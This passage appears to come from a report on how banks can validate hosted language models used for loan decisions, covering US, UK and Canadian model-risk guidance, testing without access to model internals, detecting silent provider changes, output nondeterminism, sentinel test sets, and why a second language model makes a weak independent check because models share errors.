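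The central idea is that controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, with technical sophistication mattering less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April guidance, by contrast, excludes simple rules from its scope, whatever they control.

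Examiners can sort AI uses into four illustrative tiers by factors such as a decision's consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, how autonomously the system acts, how sensitive the data are and whether someone can trace the output to a reason. Tier 4 covers the least risky uses, in which people keep control and the system handles no exposed customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1 covers critical uses with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or finances. Legal 500 reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2.

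The invented bank could be in either tier. If its software sends an offer as soon as the model replies "approve", the use resembles the Tier 1 example. If a lending officer reads the file and decides, it resembles the Tier 2 example. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* describes the OCC's warning that approval is only nominal unless the reviewer has the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change what the system produces. At half an hour per file, an officer who works 160 hours a month can properly reread 320 of the 1,000 files. If the bank employs only one such officer, people are not really deciding the other 680.

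According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC indicates that riskier uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more substantive human oversight and more rigorous testing. A higher tier does not come with a fixed set of controls, and the OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula. Putting the loan model in Tier 1 would give a validator a good argument for a larger budget, but it would not require the bank to bring in outside testers or determine how many files they read.

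According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also says that the usual practice of validating a model once before launch may be insufficient when the same input can give different outputs, or when an update to the model or its instructions changes its behaviour. Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 decisions a month, and a validator measures a 10% error rate in January. If the provider changes the model in March and the error rate rises to 15%, the bank will make 150 wrong decisions a month instead of 100, while its validation report still lists 10%. Another full validation the following January would come after ten months of higher errors.

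In 2011 the agencies already wanted banks to validate material changes to models, but a bank may not know that a hosted model has changed. The OCC therefore encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require vendors to give advance notice of material changes, and whether banks have sufficient rights to test, restrict or stop using the system. Notice would be useful to the invented bank mainly as a signal to test again, because the provider cannot tell it how the change will affect its loan decisions. A small bank may also have little power to negotiate such a clause with a large AI company, and they may disagree about which changes are "material".

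Several law firms that have summarised the framework suggest that banks compare their practices with it anyway, since examiners may refer to it. These firms sell advice to banks and have an interest in making the document seem important, but the suggestion is sensible. A bank that knows what an examiner is likely to ask can prepare its records before the visit.

### Britain and Canada

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets a different scope for its expectations. Its Supervisory Statement SS1/23, published in 2023, applies to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using internal models. Independent validation is one of its five principles. The PRA counts methods with qualitative outputs as models, so a system that returns only "approve" or "decline" can still count as one. It also asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of the framework to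 complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if those methods are not models.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions is more explicit about AI. Its Guideline E-23 includes AI and machine-learning methods in the definition of a model. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. Both regulators expect independent review, and neither exempts a model because a third party built it.

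Britain's PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, and also to validate its own use of the model. The invented bank could validate its use by rereading loan files. It would struggle to satisfy itself about the vendor's validation, because the provider is unlikely to have tested the model on the bank's definition of income. Bringing a hosted model into scope establishes that someone should validate it, but leaves the method unspecified.

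### Flexibility or a gap?

The OCC describes its recent changes as a way to reduce burdens on banks and fit supervision to each bank's risks. For generative AI, there is a good practical argument for leaving the method open. Under the April guidance, a validator of a vendor's model should understand its design and development data, but a bank that rents a hosted model may never get that information. If the agencies had extended the guidance to such models, cautious banks might have avoided useful systems, while others might have written long documents about a design they could not examine. Methods for testing language models are also changing quickly, whereas the 2011 text stayed in place for 15 years.

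Critics reply that supervisors have stepped back where banks have the least experience. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the agencies have left bankers to sort out for themselves many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI. Another opinion article there, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to face the risks. Senator Elizabeth Warren has objected to the wider loosening of supervision. FedScoop reports that she asked the three agencies to rescind changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers. She said the changes would leave banks more exposed to cyber threats.

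The novelty of generative AI is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a much weaker one for omitting advice on who should do the testing. Reviewers need expertise, independence and standing however the model works, and the lending team has the same interest in approval whether it is a language model or a scorecard. The agencies could have extended effective challenge to generative systems in one sentence and left the methods for later.

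That sentence alone would have changed less than critics might hope, because a bank can depart from the April guidance without criticism even for a model that is plainly in scope. Both readings of the US change therefore depend largely on how banks respond to advice they are not required to follow. A bank with a strong validation team can now spend its time on the models that matter most instead of on annual reviews of trivial ones, but if a bank's managers regard validation as a delay, they no longer face one of the main outside pressures to pay for it.

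The OCC's November framework narrows the gap for OCC-supervised banks, because their managers now know that examiners may ask about independent challenge, testing and vendor changes. Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI. If the invented bank had a state charter, its federal supervisor would be the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, whose examiners would not have an equivalent AI framework from their own agency.

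## Testing a hosted model without seeing inside it

A validator can learn a lot about a hosted model from its inputs and outputs alone, but the results apply only to the kinds of cases and the model version tested. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance divides validation into conceptual soundness (whether the design makes sense), outcomes analysis (whether the outputs match real outcomes) and ongoing monitoring. The guidance excludes generative models, but this division is still a sensible way to plan a test of the invented bank's loan model.

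### Judging the design

When a bank has built its own statistical scorecard, a validator can see which past applicants the developers used, which facts raise or lower the score and by how much, and what the developers tried and rejected. If the scorecard awards points for higher debt, the validator can spot the mistake without running any cases. The validator can also work out how the scorecard would treat an applicant unlike any previous one.

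The provider of a hosted model withholds nearly all of this, but it usually publishes some documentation. This often includes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, known weaknesses and results on tests the provider chose. A validator should read the documentation for facts that matter to lending, such as when the training data end, how well the model reads scanned tables and which uses the provider advises against. But the provider benefits from good results, and it tests general skills, so a high score on a mathematics exam doesn't show that the model will leave a one-off bonus out of a borrower's regular income.

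The validator can inspect all of the bank's own part of the design, and reading time is best spent there. This part includes the instructions, the software that assembles each file, the model's settings and the code that turns a reply into an offer. Suppose the instructions quote the policy correctly but ask for a single income figure. The validator could recommend asking for each payslip's regular pay and extras separately. For the applicant with the bonus, a correct reply would then list $3,400 three times and $1,800 once, making errors easier to spot.

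These outer layers can change results even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about the company's programming tool to three product changes. One was a new instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models. The API, the interface through which customers' own software reaches the models, was unaffected. A bank that buys a finished lending product built on a hosted model therefore has an extra hidden layer, whereas a bank that writes its own instructions at least knows when they change.

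Where parts of a model stay hidden, the validator has to study their behaviour instead of their design. The validator can change a single input and check whether the decision responds as it should. The validator can also compare the model with a different one, which the Federal Reserve accepts as sometimes more practical than evaluating a model's theory. These tests show what the model did with the files tried, but they are a much weaker basis than a readable formula for predicting what it will do with an unfamiliar file. The model's written reasons do not solve this problem, because a wrong approval can come with a coherent reason.

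### Test cases the model has not seen

Providers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. If a published test and its answers are in that text, a model can score well by recalling the answers. This is called test-set contamination. A bank that rents a model cannot search the training data for the test cases, as it could if it had trained the model itself.

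Suppose the bank tests its model on 200 public loan files with published answers, and the model has memorised 100 of those answers. It gets those 100 right and 90 of the other 100, so the bank measures 95% accuracy, although the model is only 90% accurate on files whose answers it hasn't memorised (all the bank's figures are illustrative).

The bank's own files are a better test. The model cannot have been trained on text that has never left the bank, or on payslips dated after its training data end. The validator can also invent files for situations too rare to find, such as an applicant with three part-time jobs, as long as the files are not adapted from published examples.

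Testing a hosted model sends the test cases to the provider. The contract should state whether the provider may keep them or train on them, and the bank must have the right to share any applicants' personal details they contain. The correct answers should stay at the bank, so staff should not use a feedback button to tell the provider which test replies were wrong. Replacing some of the cases from time to time is also sensible.

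None of this protects against a wrong answer key, such as one from the lending team's payslip spreadsheet.

### What 300 clean cases establish

Suppose the validator randomly draws 300 files of applicants with one employer and no bonuses or overtime, and the model decides all of them correctly. The validator can then say with 95% confidence that the model's error rate on such files is at most about 1%. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 files is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is just under 1%. At any higher error rate, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

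The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases, which here gives 3/300 = 1%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the bank receives 600 such files a month, the result is compatible with up to 6 wrong decisions in that time.

The bound only covers the kind of case tested. Suppose the validator had drawn the 300 files from all applicants with one employer, and 30 of those files included a one-off bonus. For files with a bonus, the evidence is 30 cases without an error, so the bound is 3/30, or 10%. The test would provide no evidence about seasonal workers. The files must also be different, because running one file 300 times measures consistency, not accuracy. If the provider replaces the model, the bound no longer applies to the model the bank is using.

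With a 10% error rate across the bank's full mix of files, a sample of 300 would contain about 30 errors. Finding 30 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%. Reading the sample would take the validator 150 hours at half an hour per file. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side would require about 3,500 files, or 1,750 hours.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

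Lenders often do outcomes analysis by back-testing, which means running a model on past cases with known results. Repayment records are limited evidence because defaults take months or years to appear and declined applicants have no loan to repay. Both limits are harder to work around when the model is hosted.

A provider may withdraw the tested version before the outcomes are known. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told users of its older image models on 2 June 2026 that it would remove them six months later, on 1 December. If a language model were withdrawn on similar notice, a bank that counts defaults within two years would still have 18 months to wait for full results on loans approved on the day of the notice. The bank could learn something about its lending policy from the eventual defaults, but too late to help it decide whether to trust the model.

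Back-testing on old loans avoids the wait, but the training data of a model trained in 2026 may cover events that happened after the loans were made. For example, the model might decline a 2022 loan to someone whose employer collapsed in 2023 because its training data included reports of the collapse, which no lender could have known about in 2022. The bank can remove employers' names and dates, but it cannot inspect the training data to confirm that the remaining details don't point to later events.

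Rereading files against the written policy remains the most practical substitute. Missed payments in the first few months can give an early warning about approvals. The bank could learn about declines by approving a small random sample of them. Suppose it lends to 40 of a month's 400 declined applicants and 12 default within two years. It would estimate that 120 of the 400 would have defaulted, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 180. But the bank would lose money on those 12 loans, break its own policy 40 times and leave some borrowers with debts they could not afford. It should therefore consider this only for small loans near the policy limit.

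### Comparison with a simpler model

A 90% accuracy rate means little until the bank knows how well something simpler would do. Suppose the validator writes a short program that applies the 40% debt limit to the income applicants typed on the form, without looking at the payslips. The month's 1,000 files might divide as follows:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model right | 820 | 80 |
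| Hosted model wrong | 50 | 50 |

The hosted model gets 900 files right each month and the program gets 870, so the bank gains 30 more correct decisions a month in exchange for the hosted model's cost and opacity. The bank should know this figure when it decides whether the hosted model is worthwhile.

A small test could easily miss this difference. On 200 files with the same proportions, only the hosted model would be right on 16 and only the program would be right on 10. Two equally accurate systems would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. With counts of 80 and 50, the chance falls to about 1%.

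The 130 files on which the two systems disagree contain half of the hosted model's errors, so a validator looking for patterns should read them first. Comparing the systems doesn't reveal the other half, because there are only two possible decisions and the systems agree whenever both are wrong. For example, if the applicant with the bonus typed $3,400 on the form, the program would decline the loan, and the disagreement would expose the model's mistake. If the applicant instead averaged the payslips, as the model did, both systems would wrongly approve the loan.

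### Why the model tested may not be the model in use

The bank's software requests a hosted model by name, and the name may be an alias that the provider can point at different versions. For instance, OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's 2023 explanation for letting customers pin a version, which was that a new model had improved on most measures but might perform worse on some tasks. A validator should record the exact version tested and check that the bank's software requests the same one.

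Even a well-known model can change greatly between versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They tested whether each version could identify the primes in a set of 1,000 numbers, half of which were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version of GPT-4 mostly skipped the steps, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. It also called almost every number composite (not prime), so a test containing only composite numbers would have made it look nearly perfect.

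These models are now old, and the study is not evidence of a secret change, because OpenAI offered the two versions under separate labels. But it does show why a bank should not carry a validation result over to a new version. It also shows why the bank's test should include both files that deserve approval and files that deserve a decline, since a model that started declining everyone would score very well on a test of declines alone.

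A provider can still change how it runs a model after a user pins the version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, looked for such changes at 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) offering four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models themselves. They sent the same prompts to each endpoint and to the original model, collected about 10 replies per prompt from each, and compared the replies position by position. If replies from the two sources differ more than repeated replies from the same source do, the endpoint's distribution of answers probably differs from the original model's.

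In simulations, this test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. In the real audit, 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's published models. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers disclosed this connection and did not share the work with any tested provider before publication.

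A statistical difference does not necessarily mean worse decisions. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap on a programming test. The invented bank also has no published original to compare with if its model's weights are secret. It can compare this month's replies with last month's, but that would not reveal a change the provider made before the bank's first test.

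Another risk is that resellers may not provide the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, and found that one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the official ones. It warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful to the official model, since the test covers only the samples examined.

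### Faults that even the provider misses

Hosted models sometimes change by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that degraded Claude's replies in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across servers. The company's evaluations missed the problem users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

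A fault like this is also hard for a customer to find. Suppose 16% of the bank's files went to faulty servers and the error rate on those files doubled to 20%. The overall error rate would rise only from 10% to 11.6%, far too little to notice in a sample of 200 files.

The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A validator's test might therefore go entirely to the right servers while some of the bank's real files went to wrong ones. Misrouting affected the same model much less on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service. The validator should therefore send test files through the same route as real ones and mix them into the daily traffic.

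### The same question, different answers

Hosted models can also give different answers when nothing has changed. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature zero, it should always choose the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same reply.

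In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same question even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment that put the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at that setting. The 1,000 replies included 80 distinct versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

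The cause is rounding combined with server traffic. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. The bank's result can therefore depend on how busy the provider is.

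Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of this method and 26 seconds without it. Providers could offer repeatable answers if they accepted slower responses, but customers cannot make this change themselves.

Different wording is harmless to the bank if the decision and the extracted figures stay the same. The validator should run each test file several times and report how often the decision changes. If a file with debt payments at 39.9% of income gets "approve" in seven runs and "decline" in three, the bank should know that the applicant's result depends partly on chance, which it couldn't learn from a single run.

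### Watching for changes from outside

Because replies vary, a monitor has to look for shifts in their pattern rather than a single unfamiliar answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this when a provider returns the logarithms of its token probabilities, or logprobs. Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x" and asked for a one-token reply. They then averaged each token's logprob over 24 readings and compared the averages with those from the next 24. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

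The researchers watched 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks' rate was 2.2, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. Dividing 3 by 6.9, as in the 300-case calculation, suggests that OpenAI's true rate could still have been as high as about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

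These changes are only suspected, because the providers did not confirm them individually. Two of the providers contacted never replied. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. At least one of the 37 suspected changes was probably superficial, since the decoded tokens changed but the probabilities did not. But the researchers counted only large shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones.

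Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the text of the reply. They look for short prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most probable first token. At temperature zero, an unchanged model will sometimes return one and sometimes the other, but even a slight change to the weights is likely to break the tie, so that only one appears.

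Three new readings of one such prompt would not be enough, because if both tokens were still equally likely, all three readings would match a quarter of the time by chance. With five independent prompts, the chance of this happening for all of them falls to about 1 in 1,000. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice in which Together AI said it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who had not read the notice would have been using the new model under the old name.

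A more sensitive test is not always more useful. *AgentProv* (2026) compared three tests on nine endpoints. Its own test, based on which software tool a model chooses, accepted seven as matching the reference model. The test by Gao and colleagues, which compares wording, accepted one, and a third test accepted two. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were correct. One plausible explanation for the disagreement is that hidden instructions from the provider changed the wording without affecting the choice of tool.

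Changes in wording matter much less to the invented bank than changes in decisions. A cheap probe can detect that something has changed, but the bank then needs loan files to find out whether its decisions have changed too.

### A sentinel set of loan files

A sentinel set is a fixed, private set of cases that the bank runs repeatedly to detect changes in a hosted model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a similar system, which repeatedly sends an endpoint the same prompts and measures how much the replies have changed. A bank can instead use loan files with known correct answers, which also show whether the model has become less accurate.

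Suppose the provider's update lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%. If the bank draws new random files in each period, the number it needs per period is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting apparent rises as well as falls, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The terms in the second bracket measure how much each result varies by chance, and 0.05 is the fall to be detected. Rereading 680 new files would take 340 hours each time.

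Rerunning the same files after an update can take far fewer files than drawing a new sample. Each file tends to stay about as easy or hard for the model, and chance differences between two samples of applicants no longer affect the comparison. Suppose a sentinel set has 280 files, and the model gets 252 right before the update and 238 after it, with 20 files going from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. If the update had not affected accuracy, the 26 switches would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur about 1% of the time. If the same totals had come from two separate samples of 280, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the bank could not confidently conclude that accuracy had changed.

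The saving depends on how many files switch. Each row below describes the same fall from 90% to 85%, with the same false-alarm limit and chance of detection.

| Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Files needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 155 |
| 7% | 2% | about 280 |
| 10% | 5% | about 470 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | about 690 |

In the last row, the two versions' errors are unrelated, and reusing the files gives no advantage. The bank cannot know in advance which row will apply. It can at least run the set twice on the first day to learn how many decisions switch when the model has not changed.

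The larger saving may be in labour. Expert reviewers spend 140 hours working out the correct answers for 280 files, and they do this only once. After that, a program can compare each new set of decisions with those answers, so a run costs only the provider's fee. The answers stay valid until the lending policy changes.

Random selection keeps the set representative of the bank's applicants. The validator could add a separate group of files close to the 40% limit, because decisions near a boundary are probably the first to switch, as with the tied tokens. These files should not count towards the accuracy estimate, since they are harder than average. The validator should also keep the whole set away from the lending team, so that it remains a fair test.

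Frequent testing produces false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly runs would cause two or three a year on average, even if the model never changed. The bank could use a stricter limit, or treat the first alarm as a reason to repeat the run rather than as proof of a problem.

A sentinel set also cannot show that the applicants have changed. If the bank starts receiving many files from seasonal workers, accuracy on the fixed set may stay at 90% while accuracy on new files falls. The bank needs to reread a random sample of recent files as well, even if it is small.

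### When to validate again

Contracts and provider notices will not cover every occasion for retesting, so the bank should set its own triggers and scale each response to what may have changed.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| The provider announces a new version or retires the old one | Run both versions on the sentinel set and on fresh files before switching |
| The bank changes its instructions, settings, document software or hosting company | Run the sentinel set before and after, then test fresh files |
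| The bank changes its lending policy | Correct the answers first, then test again |
| A new type of applicant appears | Test fresh files of that type |
| A cheap probe detects a change | Run the sentinel set |
| Accuracy on the sentinel set falls | Repeat the run, and start a full validation if the fall persists |
| Complaints or rereading reveal a cluster of similar errors | Test more files of that kind |
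| A year passes without any of these | Reread a fresh random sample |

The bank needs to test a new version even if the provider reports that it is better. It also needs to retest its corrections to the model's stated confidence, because it fitted them to the old version's answers. The best time to compare the two versions is before the provider withdraws the old one, while the bank can still run both on the same files and postpone the switch.

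After an unannounced change, the bank may have no old version to return to, and it has to decide what to do with new applications while the validator works. Referring them all to lending officers is safest, but would occupy about three officers full-time. A bank that has replaced those officers with the model will be under pressure to keep using it before anyone knows how much worse it has become.

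## Why a second language model is a weak independent check

In a second-model check, another language model repeats or judges the decision. The model can read a loan file in seconds, while an officer at the invented bank takes half an hour to reread one. This makes the check an obvious way to look for the 100 wrong decisions among the month's 1,000 (all the bank's figures are illustrative).

The bank can have a second model repeat the decision by sending it the same file and instructions. It then refers the case to an officer if the two answers differ. Alternatively, the bank can have the second model judge the decision by sending it the file with the first model's reply and asking whether the decision is right. A developer can build either version quickly, without writing a rule for every payslip layout. The second model can also assess free text, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment,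 which an ordinary program cannot easily do.

The check's usefulness depends on its catch rate, which is the share of wrong decisions it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of right decisions it flags. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a judge that answered "correct" for all 1,000 files would be right 90% of the time without catching any of the wrong decisions.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

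Suppose each model is wrong on a share p of the files, and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, an error by one model makes an error by the other no more likely. If r is 1, they are wrong on exactly the same files. The probability that both are wrong on a file is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the probability if the errors are independent, and the second is what shared errors add to it. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each model is scored 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, each score has a variance of p × (1 − p). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both models are wrong minus p², and the correlation r is this covariance divided by the variance.

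For the bank, p is 10%. If the models' errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of files, so the second model catches 90 of the 100 wrong decisions. At r = 0.5, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of files, so the second model catches only 45.

| Error correlation | Both wrong, per 1,000 files | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions flagged | Wrong among decisions the models agree on |
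|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 | 72 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 45 | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 | 18 | 8.5% |

The last column matters most if the bank acts whenever the models agree. At r = 0.5, agreement lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.0%, but a bank that assumed independence would expect 1.2%. Half of the flags are false alarms in every row, because when two equally accurate models disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be wrong.

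These figures are for a yes-or-no decision, where two wrong models always agree. If there are more possible answers, two wrong models may disagree, which would reveal a problem. The bank should therefore compare the figures each model extracts as well as their decisions. This comparison would still miss the error for the applicant with the one-off bonus if both models averaged the three payslips and got $4,000.

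### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same task, and the system uses the majority answer. Calculations of the method's reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers ran 27 programs that had each passed 200 test cases on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

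The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were ordinary mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, leading people who work separately to make the same mistakes there. Similarly, a payslip that includes a bonus could be a hard part of a loan file for any model.

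Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately. They had originally warned that their result might not extend to other programs. They had concluded only that using several versions might be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was pointless.

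Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They tested 48 programs written by models from several companies, again on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of the joint failures to passages where the specification was hard or ambiguous. If the bank's policy is unclear about what counts as regular income, two models could misread it in the same way.

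Even so, combining programs in threes and taking the majority answer cut average failures per million cases from 387 to 131. A bank with two models can't outvote a wrong answer, but it can refer disagreements to an officer. The experiment therefore supports redundancy, as long as the bank does not calculate its benefit as if errors were independent.

### How often language models share errors

Language models from different companies have learned from much of the same public text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten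 options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A bank that buys its second model from another supplier may therefore get a model much more similar to the first than it expects.

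Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions, which resembles checking a loan file against a policy. They measured how far each rating differed from a human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. This probably overstates how often the models were really wrong together, because an odd human rating makes both look wrong in the same direction.

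Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, give figures for more recent models that can be used directly in the formula. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two replies in 400 pairs with a known preferred answer. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). When one model was wrong, another was wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected from independent errors. On 300 pairs about the safety of replies, accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

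Changing provider made little difference on the first test. Pairs of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. On the safety test, pairs from different providers had the more similar errors.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found similar values with questions that a program could grade. Among 15 models, the average correlation was 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. It was only slightly higher within model families than between them (0.53 against 0.46 on the mixed set, and 0.40 against 0.38 on the harder one). If two models both had the bank's 10% error rate, the second would catch about 56 of the first's 100 wrong decisions at a correlation of 0.38, and about 40 at 0.56.

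None of these tests used loan files, so the bank's figure could be higher or lower. Some of the correlation comes from questions that are hard for every strong model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for this difficulty, the average correlation among six leading models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 on the first test. This helps explain the shared errors but doesn't improve the bank's check, because a wrong approval gets through whether both models err from a shared tendency or because the file is difficult.

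Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious concern. If the key is wrong on a question, every good model appears to fail it, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors for models that are 92% accurate than for weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely altered the correlation for a group of weaker models, but this is less reassuring for the strongest models.

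### Would a weaker or a third model help?

Hossain and colleagues also paired leading models with small open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. On the first test, these pairs had an error correlation of only 0.07. A low correlation is desirable in an independent check, but the small models were right only 66% of the time, which limits their value as checks.

If the bank used a second model that was wrong on 34% of files, and its errors had a correlation of 0.07 with the first model's, both models would be wrong on about 44 files per 1,000. This comes from the formula for models with different error rates, p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). The table compares this second model with one that is as accurate as the first but whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first model's.

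| Second model | Files flagged | Wrong decisions caught | Officers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 34%, correlation 0.07 | 352 | 56 | 176 hours |
| Wrong on 10%, correlation 0.56 | 79 | 40 | 40 hours |

The weaker model catches 16 more errors but takes officers an extra 136 hours. If they spent those hours rereading random files from the rest, they would find about 18 errors. A low correlation is therefore of little use if it comes from the second model making many unrelated mistakes.

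Adding a third strong model makes joint errors harder to estimate. Chen proves that pairwise correlations alone cannot determine how often three or more models are all wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the rate that standard statistical models based on pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate rests on only 17 questions, but it suggests that a bank should count joint errors directly instead of extrapolating from pairs.

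In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from the weaker models' votes. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which would also make their agreement misleading.

### Judges that favour familiar answers

Asking the second model to judge a reply, rather than make the decision again, adds another problem because the judge sees a finished argument and might check only whether its parts agree. The reply for the applicant with the bonus was wrong but consistent, so such a judge would accept it without checking the payslips.

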